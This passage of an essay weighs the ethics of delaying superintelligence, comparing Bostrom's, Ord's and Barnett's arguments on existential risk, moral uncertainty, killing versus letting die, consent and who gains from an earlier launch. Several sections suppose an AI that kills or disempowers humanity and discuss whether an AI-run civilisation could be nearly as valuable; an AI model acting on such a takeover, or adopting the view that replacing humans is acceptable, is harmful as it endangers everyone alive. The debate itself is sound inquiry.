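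Ord doesn't claim that progress is bad, and he gives a way to rescue it. Suppose the final days will be ten times as good as today, and let *q* be the probability that the end date is fixed. Moving history forward by a day gains 9 units if the end is fixed and loses 1 if it isn't, so it is worthwhile on average when

9*q* − (1 − *q*) > 0

which is true for any *q* above 10%. Someone who expects a wonderful future and thinks humanity has a fair chance of lasting until an outside event ends it can therefore still favour speed.

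The gain from advancing progress is small, however, compared with the gain from improving humanity's chance of survival. Ord calculates that, if humanity would otherwise last a million years at a steady high level, advancing progress by a year is worth about as much as raising the chance of surviving present dangers by one in a million. He thinks the improvement in survival would be much easier to achieve, since advancing the whole world by a year might take as much work as everyone alive does in a year.

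### Dangers that build up during a delay

On the impersonal view, then, the main question about a delay is whether it lowers the total risk of catastrophe. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives two ways a delay could raise that risk. AI may advance suddenly when a pause ends, and other dangerous technologies, such as engineered viruses, would continue to threaten people during the delay.

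Speed can then be valuable for reasons unrelated to the death toll. Many people who study extinction believe humanity is in a "time of perils", a dangerous period that could end once people have better defences. Suppose existential risk during this period is 0.1% a year and AI would eliminate it. Reaching safety a year sooner then lowers total existential risk by about 0.1 percentage points, which on Bostrom's calculation is worth a million years of delay. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) includes a similar case for faster science. Yudkowsky also reasoned this way in 2000, when he wanted superintelligence to arrive before dangerous nanotechnology.

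As in Binder's model, this 0.1% has to be weighed against whatever safety researchers achieve during the year of delay. If they learn nothing, the other dangers make waiting the worse choice.

The 2023 report, by contrast, considers science in general. It argues that extinction is too unlikely to guide science policy, and that the evidence that faster science makes it more likely is too weak. It recommends pursuing faster science and lower technological risk as separate aims. The point about weak evidence is a good one. But a low risk doesn't by itself settle the matter for someone who accepts Bostrom's numbers, because on those numbers lowering the probability of extinction by one in a billion would justify a year's delay. To set the risk aside, that person also needs a reason to think that speed has no predictable effect on it.

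### Whether anyone can predict effects that far ahead

Barnett, who wants faster AI development for the sake of people alive today, doubts that anyone can predict how present choices will affect the world in millions of years, because most effects of an action fade or get lost among other causes. He complains that supporters of delay compare the short-term benefits of faster AI with the supposed long-term benefits of safety research, when faster AI has long-term effects too.

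For example, he suggests that building AI quickly might make a very large population more likely in the distant future. He considers this speculative, but no more so than the claim that today's safety research will shape the values of AIs far in the future. He would therefore mostly choose whatever seems better in the short term.

Ord has a good answer for human extinction. Extinction could happen in our own time, people could prevent it, and nobody could recover from it. Someone who prevents it in 2035 can know she has affected whether people exist a million years later without predicting what they will be doing. Even if another intelligent species evolved after 300 million years and did just as well, humanity's extinction would waste those 300 million years, so reducing the risk by one percentage point would still be worth a delay of three million years.

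Supporters of delay still have to know that a pause would lower the risk, which is a serious difficulty because a pause can backfire in many ways. If it is as likely to raise the risk by a percentage point as to lower it by one, the two effects cancel out, however large the future is. But this uncertainty is as much a problem for people who care only about those alive now, because it concerns the next few decades.

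Barnett accepts that preventing an asteroid impact would matter for the distant future. He denies that AI is like an asteroid.

### A future run by AI

An asteroid that killed everyone might leave the Earth without any civilisation, whereas an AI that took over might kill or disempower humans and then build its own, perhaps one that spread across the galaxy. Barnett argues that if AIs in that civilisation had experiences or preferences that mattered morally, most of the value Bostrom hoped for could still exist. An impartial utilitarian shouldn't care whether the beings who enjoy the future are human.

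He therefore thinks the usual case for delay rests on a preference for the human species rather than concern for the people now alive. Every generation of humans dies and hands the world to others, and he finds it unclear that handing it to AIs would be much worse. He still thinks it would be terrible if AI killed everyone alive, but that harm would fall on existing people, who could also die if AI comes too late to cure them.

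The argument in *Astronomical Waste* has a gap because it treats existential catastrophe as the loss of nearly all future value, while a future run by AIs could still have value. How much this matters depends on how good that future would be. If its expected value is a fraction *k* of the value of a future guided by humans, reducing the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point is worth (1 − *k*) × 10 million years of delay.

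| Value of the AI future, compared with the human one | Delay worth accepting for one point less risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 million years |
| 50% | 5 million years |
| 99% | 100,000 years |
| 99.999% | 100 years |
| The same or more | None |

A merely decent AI civilisation would therefore make little practical difference to the case for delay. Barnett's argument works only if the expected value of an AI civilisation is very nearly as high as that of a human future, or higher. He thinks it might be, and that people shouldn't assume it would be worse, since nobody knows.

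There are several reasons to expect the AIs' civilisation to be worse. Nobody knows whether the AIs would be conscious, and if they weren't, their civilisation might contain no well-being. Even conscious AIs could want things that do little for anyone's welfare, including their own. An AI that killed eight billion people to get its way would also have shown that it cared very little about others. Barnett can reply that AIs will learn from human writing and may share many human values, and that humans treat farm animals badly. These points make a good AI future possible, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if the considerations balanced to within a thousandth of a percent.

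Some people who favour delay acknowledge that they prefer humans to AIs. They want their descendants, their culture and the things they love to continue, and would think it a disaster to lose them even if happy AIs took their place. That is a coherent reason to be cautious, although, as Barnett says, it isn't impartial utilitarianism.

To show how limited this preference is, he describes two futures. In one, everyone alive enjoys another hundred years in a utopia and then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens take over the world. In the other, everyone has two hellish years and a painful death, and new humans replace them. He expects most people to prefer the first, and he is probably right. But the living fare so much better in it that this choice would show only that people care about more than the survival of the species, not how much risk they would accept to protect it.

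### Living people as a rounding error

Barnett also rejects the impersonal view directly. He says that if each of more than 10^23 possible people has significant moral weight, the billions alive now become a rounding error. He calls this "a ghastly moral stance" and says he would reject it even if he thought AI was more dangerous.

Many people share his discomfort. On Bostrom's numbers, a government would be justified in letting everyone now alive die of curable diseases if that lowered existential risk by a tiny fraction of a percentage point. Most people who care about future generations would refuse to go that far. Some may conclude that possible lives matter less than actual ones, or that we can ask only so much of living people for the sake of people who may never exist.

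Barnett points to falling birth rates and to how little countries sacrifice to limit climate change as evidence that few people are longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future. He also cites a study by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, who found that people don't consider human extinction uniquely bad when asked about it in a simple way. But more participants did when the researchers asked them to think about the long-term consequences, so people who rarely think about extinction may have no settled opinion on it.

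### Giving some weight to both views

Someone who isn't sure which view is right still has to decide whether to support a delay. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, and they disagree about how to deal with it.

One method is to follow whichever view seems most likely to be true. A person who is 60% confident in the person-affecting view would then ignore future generations completely. If her confidence fell to 49%, she would consider almost nothing except future generations. That change seems too abrupt for such an important decision.

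Another method multiplies what is at stake on each view by the probability that the view is correct. The delay described at the start of this section lowers the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. It results in a net loss of 54 million lives if only people alive now count, but saves about 100 billion if everyone who might live in the next million years counts. Under this method, a person who values a life equally on both views should support the delay if she thinks the impersonal view has at least a 1 in 1,900 chance of being right.

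Under this method, the impersonal view determines the result in nearly every case, because its numbers are always larger. Barnett's complaint that living people become a rounding error then applies even to someone who is almost certain Barnett is right. The calculation also assumes that the two views measure value in the same units, and there is no agreed way to check that.

The "moral parliament" that Bostrom mentioned when he defended his 2026 paper avoids some of this. Each view gets delegates in proportion to how likely it seems, and the delegates bargain. Those for future generations would care a great deal about small reductions in risk and hardly at all about a few years' wait, which would matter to the delegates for people alive now. They could agree to delay for as long as safety was improving quickly, and meanwhile to spend much more on ageing research, speed up drug approvals and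 provide wide access to safe medical AI. People would then have a better chance of surviving the wait, and future generations would lose little.

The two views also agree more often than the gap between their break-even points suggests. The table assumes that superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths if it went well.

| Effect of a year's delay on existential risk | For people alive now | Counting future generations |
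|---|---|---|
| Lowers it by 2 points | Wait | Wait |
| Lowers it by 0.2 points | Go ahead | Wait |
| No effect | Go ahead | Go ahead, to save those who would die waiting |
| Raises it | Go ahead | Go ahead |

The views conflict only in the second row, which is the likely case if the risk is already low. Barnett says his case for speed depends largely on the risk being low, so he and a longtermist could agree on every estimate of the danger and still disagree about whether to wait.

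## Whether delay is killing, and who may take the gamble

If, as Andreessen claims, blocking an AI that could have saved lives is "a form of murder", then supporters of a pause are proposing to kill millions of people.

Fortune (2023) responded by asking whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. Hardly anyone was, but a pause on general-purpose AI would still slow medicine if the cures depend on such AI, so this response doesn't fully answer the accusation.

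A murderer normally kills someone on purpose. People who die during a pause die of heart disease or cancer, and nobody who supports the pause wants them to die. To justify the accusation of murder, Andreessen would have to show that letting people die can be as bad as killing them, and that it doesn't matter whether the deaths were intended.

### Killing and letting die

The philosopher James Rachels wrote the best-known attack on the idea that killing is worse than letting die. *The withholding/withdrawing distinction in the end-of-life debate* retells his two cases. Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but his cousin slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches. Most people think Jones is as bad as Smith, and Rachels concludes that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance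 in itself.

But Jones wants the boy dead and could save him with no effort. Without those features, most people judge killing more harshly than letting someone die. They would condemn a man who poisoned a child abroad far more than a man who didn't donate to a charity that could have saved one. Rachels's example shows that letting someone die can be as bad as killing, but not that it always is.

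Many consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, accept the stronger conclusion. In *Free Riders and Pious Sons*, Harris and Sarah Chan hold that failing to prevent harm is as "morally reprehensible" as doing it directly. They infer that people have a duty to support medical research, provided the burden and risk to themselves are reasonable. When the philosopher Iain Brassington objected that research is only one way to rescue people, they agreed that other duties may sometimes come first. By their standard, someone who slows AI to prevent extinction is choosing one rescue over another. Calling this murder doesn't help decide whether the choice is right, which depends on how many people each rescue would save.

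Andreessen could make a better argument than Rachels's by pointing out that a government that bans a technology also stops other people from helping. If neglecting research on ageing is like walking past a drowning child, an enforced pause is more like holding back the lifeguard. The water kills the child, but most people would say that the person who held back the lifeguard did something close to killing.

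Yet people may stop a rescuer who endangers others. A police officer can stop an ambulance from racing through a crowd, even if the patient dies as a result. Whether the officer was right depends on how likely the driver was to hit someone, how many people were in the way, and whether another route was open. Judging whether to delay AI likewise requires an estimate of the risk.

Intentions matter too, at least to people who aren't consequentialists. A pause on AI would achieve its purpose even if nobody died while it lasted, whereas a murderer's plan fails if the victim survives. The traditional doctrine of double effect permits harm that a person foresees but doesn't intend, if the good they achieve is large enough and they have no less harmful way to achieve it. A government whose pause also blocked safe medical tools would fail the last condition, and although it wouldn't be guilty of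 murder, it would have let people die for no good reason.

### Cures that nobody has yet

Doctors take withholding a treatment very seriously once they know it works. *Clinical equipoise and ethical challenges in expanding endovascular stroke thrombectomy practice* discusses trials of thrombectomy, a procedure that removes a clot from an artery in the brain, in which comparison groups didn't receive the procedure. When the results began to show a clear benefit, continuing a trial meant knowingly denying those patients a treatment that could save them, which the article says people can reasonably regard as causing harm. Earlier in the trials, doctors had done nothing wrong by giving these patients the usual care, because nobody yet knew which treatment was better.

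AI's cures for ageing don't exist yet, so nobody can withhold them. But the people who would die without them are no less real. Savulescu (2015), in *Should bioethics "get out of the way of research"?*, imagines a disease that kills 100,000 people a year. Each year's delay in finding the cure means 100,000 lives lost, and "we just cannot see whose lives". He has also argued that whoever delays such a cure for a year is responsible for all those deaths.

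Savulescu is right that a death matters as much when nobody can name the victim. But hospital staff who withhold a drug that works know that patients will die, while delaying a research project may lead to many deaths or none.

The claim that everyone who causes a delay is responsible for the deaths is harder to accept. In his example, each day of delay leads to about 274 deaths. A scientist whose two-week holiday held up the project would then be responsible for more than 3,800 deaths, which is absurd. Responsibility must also depend on whether the delay was reasonable.

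Savulescu objects to "unnecessary and inefficient ethics review", but he wants to keep ethics review. He also criticises it for missing real dangers. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of a liver disease, died in a gene therapy trial that Savulescu thinks should have enrolled babies with the lethal form instead. Ellen Roche, a volunteer in an asthma study, died because the researchers hadn't systematically reviewed the earlier literature. A reviewer can therefore be responsible for deaths by stopping good research or by letting bad research through, and Savulescu says it isn't obvious whether bioethics has done more good than harm.

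### Deaths caused by speed

In *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'*, a critic notes that Andreessen doesn't call deaths that result from a lack of oversight "murder". If we hold people who delay AI responsible for every death it might have prevented, we must surely also hold people who hurry it responsible for every death it causes.

The law has been lenient with developers so far. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. If Uber didn't commit murder when its own car ran someone over, neither does a regulator who delays self-driving cars when a human driver has a fatal crash that a computer might have avoided.

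Superintelligence raises the same issue on a much larger scale. Suppose a company launches it a year sooner. For a consequentialist who counts only the lives of people alive now, this is worse than waiting if it raises the risk of extinction by more than the break-even 0.76 percentage points, and better if it raises the risk by less. Supporters and opponents of the earlier launch could accuse each other of mass killing, but nobody knows how much it would raise the risk.

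People who think killing is worse than letting die should be more cautious. Suppose they consider causing a death ten times as bad as failing to prevent one, and believe that AI developers would be causing the deaths in an AI catastrophe. A year's delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.076 percentage points, instead of 0.76.

If letting people die is as bad as killing them, as Andreessen's accusation of murder implies, then AI companies are just as responsible for the deaths they risk causing. If it isn't as bad, delay is hard to describe as murder, and launching a dangerous AI needs a stronger justification. An accelerationist can still argue that a particular delay would be a terrible mistake.

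### Consent to a risk that everyone shares

The heart patient in Bostrom's surgery analogy decides for herself, and can ask about the risks, find another surgeon or refuse. Superintelligence would endanger everyone, including people who had refused the gamble, were too young to understand it or had never heard of it. One reader of Piper's essay compared this to forcing the whole world to board an aeroplane.

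*Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, a 2026 commentary, argues that slow ethics committees condemn the patients they are supposed to protect. It says that when a disease is certain to kill and a treatment might work, the dying person should have real authority over whether to join a trial. This is a strong argument for letting dying people risk their own lives, but it doesn't entitle them to accept risks on other people's behalf.

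Not everyone who might benefit from faster development wants it. Another reader of Piper's essay had thought about AI and medicine while their wife was dying, and still favoured caution, knowing that people like her wouldn't live to benefit.

Häggström argues for informed consent in a 2025 paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. He admits that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a complete ban, which he thinks may be too much, so he settles for a solid majority of the world's population. He calls Bostrom's silence on consent a sign of a "shockingly elitist mindset".

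Accelerationists can reply that nobody consented to the present situation either. People didn't choose to age, and terminally ill patients haven't agreed to a pause. Bostrom comes close to this reply when he writes that "the baseline is not safe". The reply does show that unanimous consent can't be the rule, since one objector could then veto a launch and another a pause.

But the reply doesn't make consent unnecessary. Nobody consents to having cancer, and the disease is a reason to offer surgery, yet a surgeon still needs the patient's permission to operate.

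Doctors can treat an unconscious patient without consent in an emergency, and governments impose some risks on everybody. A speed limit of 100 km/h allows deaths that a limit of 50 would prevent. The people who die didn't individually agree to the limit, but they did have a vote, and voters can change it after seeing the results. People who died during a pause would have no say in ending it, but the surviving voters could end it after a year, while an extinction would leave nobody to change the decision.

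Some philosophers would ask what people would agree to if they knew the odds but not their own fate. They imagine an epidemic in which everyone will fall unconscious and one person in six will survive naturally. Doctors could kill one natural survivor and use that person's antibodies to save five others. Nobody knows in advance who the natural survivors are, so each person has a one in six chance of living without the intervention and a five in six chance with it. Everybody therefore has a selfish reason to vote for it.

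If the odds for superintelligence were as good and as equal, launching it without asking everybody would seem less outrageous. But they aren't equal. People already know whether they are 20 or 90, and whether they are ill, and this changes which gamble is good for them.

### Who gains from an earlier date

Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch. The old and the sick may not live long enough to benefit from a later, safer one. People whose lives are hard have less to lose and would gain more if life afterwards were much better.

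Bostrom's timing formula can show how much the best launch date differs from person to person. The table assumes that researchers remove 10% of the risk each year and that a successful launch gives people 1,400 years of life. Only the 40-year row uses his own figure for remaining life.

| Expected years left without superintelligence | Starting risk 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
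| 10 | Launch now | 4 months | 4.8 years |
| 40 | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 60 | 4.0 years | 12.7 years | 17.2 years |

For a person with a year to live, an immediate launch is best even if there is an 80% chance that it kills everyone. Someone with 60 years left should want to wait 17 years. The gap between their ideal waiting times is probably wider in reality, because the formula gives the younger person a 1.7% yearly risk of death, far more than most healthy 20-year-olds face for decades.

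Many governments and economists accept prioritarianism, the view that helping people who are badly off should count for more. Suppose a delay would cost a million sick people five years of expected life each and gain a million healthy people six years each. A planner who treats all years equally would choose the delay. If each year for the sick counts one and a half times, their loss becomes 7.5 weighted years each, which is more than the six the healthy gain, so the planner should go ahead without the delay. Bostrom therefore thinks prioritarianism shortens the best delay.

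Bostrom considers whether poor countries might be an exception, because their populations are younger. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in average years remaining is much smaller, but he says it doesn't disappear, so people in poor countries still tend to have less time to wait.

The effect of prioritarianism also depends on how a person's age affects how badly off they are. Bostrom discusses four possibilities.

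| What makes someone worse off | Who gets extra weight | Effect on the best date |
|---|---|---|
| Having few years left | The old and the sick | Earlier |
| Having lived few years so far | The young | Later |
| Having a short life in total | In rich countries, mostly older people | Earlier there, unclear in poor countries |
| Dying before about 70 (the "full cup") | The young | Much later |

Bostrom rejects the second possibility with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a genetic condition that will kill each of them at 30. There is only one dose of a drug that would let either live to 50. Bostrom thinks the 10-year-old has no stronger claim just because he has lived for less time. This seems right, since both would otherwise die at 30. The example also suggests that the total length of a life matters more than a person's present age.

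By that measure, people now about 80 may be the worst off in rich countries. Younger people can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress, while centenarians have already lived longer than most newborns will. In poor countries, many children still die very young, and Bostrom doesn't work out which age group has the shortest lives overall.

Old people's concern for their relatives, however, is a slight reason to wait. The people they love are mostly younger, and if the wishes of the old count for more, so does their wish to protect their grandchildren.

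Prioritarianism supports speed only if the people it prioritizes receive the treatment. In a column carried by The Moscow Times (2012) and the South China Morning Post, the philosopher Peter Singer imagined a poor majority dying when the rich were only a tenth of the way through their lives. He reported de Grey's answer that prices would fall, as they had for computers and AIDS drugs. Prices may well fall eventually, but a poor person who would die before then has no medical reason to accept any extra risk of extinction.

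The people who choose the launch date have a personal incentive to go ahead, like a surgeon who gets paid only if the patient agrees to the operation. Bostrom acknowledges that those who take part in a successful launch might gain far more profit and glory than everyone else, and that citizens of the leading country might also gain more.

Bostrom also worries that decision-makers who are neither very old nor very sick would have personal reasons to wait, and that when the agreed date arrived, a new group in the same position might postpone it again. The most powerful people may not fit this description, since Trump is 80 and Xi Jinping is 73.

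A world vote would help with conflicts of interest, but it wouldn't protect minorities. Only about a tenth of the world's population is 65 or older, so everyone else could outvote them even if they all wanted an early launch. Häggström's solid majority could therefore approve a delay that most of the people likely to die during it opposed.

### The 97% deal

In Bostrom's comparison of launching now with never launching, a launch raises life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below about 97%. He adds in a footnote that the risk can also mean the expected fraction of humanity that dies. A reader on the forum where he posted the paper based an objection on this.

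Suppose a treatment would give 3% of people 1,400 more years of life by killing the other 97%. Average life expectancy would still rise slightly, so under the model, the treatment would be worthwhile even though it would kill almost eight billion people to extend the lives of about 246 million. The reader expected nearly everyone to find this morally reprehensible.

The critic then argued that the deal is horrible but Bostrom's gamble is worse, because the gamble leaves a 97% chance that nobody survives, while the deal is certain to leave enough people to have children and continue humanity. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should therefore prefer the deal.

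Bostrom replied that he had never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. The simple model shows only that a launch would increase life expectancy. It doesn't account for how the years are distributed or whether each extra year is worth as much as the last. He added that a lottery gives people equal chances but very unequal results, which matters to some egalitarians, whereas a catastrophe that kills everyone at least has an equal result.

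He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue. Many people would agree, but anyone who calls delay murder cannot easily give this answer. If the difference between killing and allowing can excuse a risky launch, it can also excuse a pause that lets people die of natural causes. Developers who switch on a superintelligence would also be doing more than allowing progress to continue.

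The reader accepted the correction about 97% but thought the problem remained in the later models. With a starting risk of 50% and safety improving by 5% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 32%. If only the average number of years matters, launching then is as good as killing 32% of the people alive at the time for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Bostrom's calculation can still be correct about life expectancy, but a government that would refuse to kill a third of its citizens to benefit the others needs a further reason to accept the gamble.

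### What surveys have asked

Surveys could show what risks people would accept. A limited search found none that asked people to weigh a risk of extinction against cures, a longer life or faster AI, though several recent surveys asked about part of this trade-off.

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a poll of 3,008 registered American voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. About 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Voters who think extinction is likely but didn't name AI don't necessarily accept the risk. They may think the danger is far away, or that rent and healthcare are more urgent.

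In informal online polls of Americans, with a few hundred respondents per question, 75% called building superintelligent AI a bad idea and 6% a good one. For AI that improves itself, the figures were 69% and 12%. Neither question mentioned what people would gain by taking the risk. The organisers of another AI survey said they didn't know whether people would have answered differently if the questions had explained the downsides of stricter policies.

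Research!America found that Americans aged 18 to 24 were more likely than older people to call AI a risk and much less likely to call it a benefit. This fits Bostrom's analysis, since young people have more time to wait. But Research!America suggests that they may be worried about jobs and the climate, so the finding is weak evidence that they weighed the danger of AI against their chances of dying before it could cure them.

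In National Geographic's *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life*, a third of respondents would give up alcohol forever for ten more healthy years, but only 15% would give up their favourite food. And 64% would choose a shorter life free from physical and mental decline over a longer one with the frailty of old age. This suggests that many people would value rejuvenation more than extra years of poor health. However, these questions were about personal sacrifices, and respondents didn't have to decide whether to endanger anyone else.

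In a more rigorous study, *For Shorter or Poorer*, Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2025) used randomised survey experiments to ask 20,000 people in seven middle- and high-income countries to choose between a longer life and a less poor one. Typical respondents would spend no more than about two years in poverty to gain one more year of life. People can evidently answer hard questions about how long and how well they want to live, so researchers could ask similar ones about AI.

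A useful survey question would describe both the launch and the wait. For example, it could say that an AI launched today has a 5% chance of killing everyone and otherwise lets people stay healthy for centuries, while waiting ten years lowers the risk to 2%. It could then ask people to choose a launch date for themselves and, separately, for the world. Researchers would need to vary the numbers and the wording, because people's answers about longer life depend heavily on what they imagine it would be like. Nobody has yet asked such a question, so Häggström's guess that ordinary people would refuse even a 1% risk remains untested.
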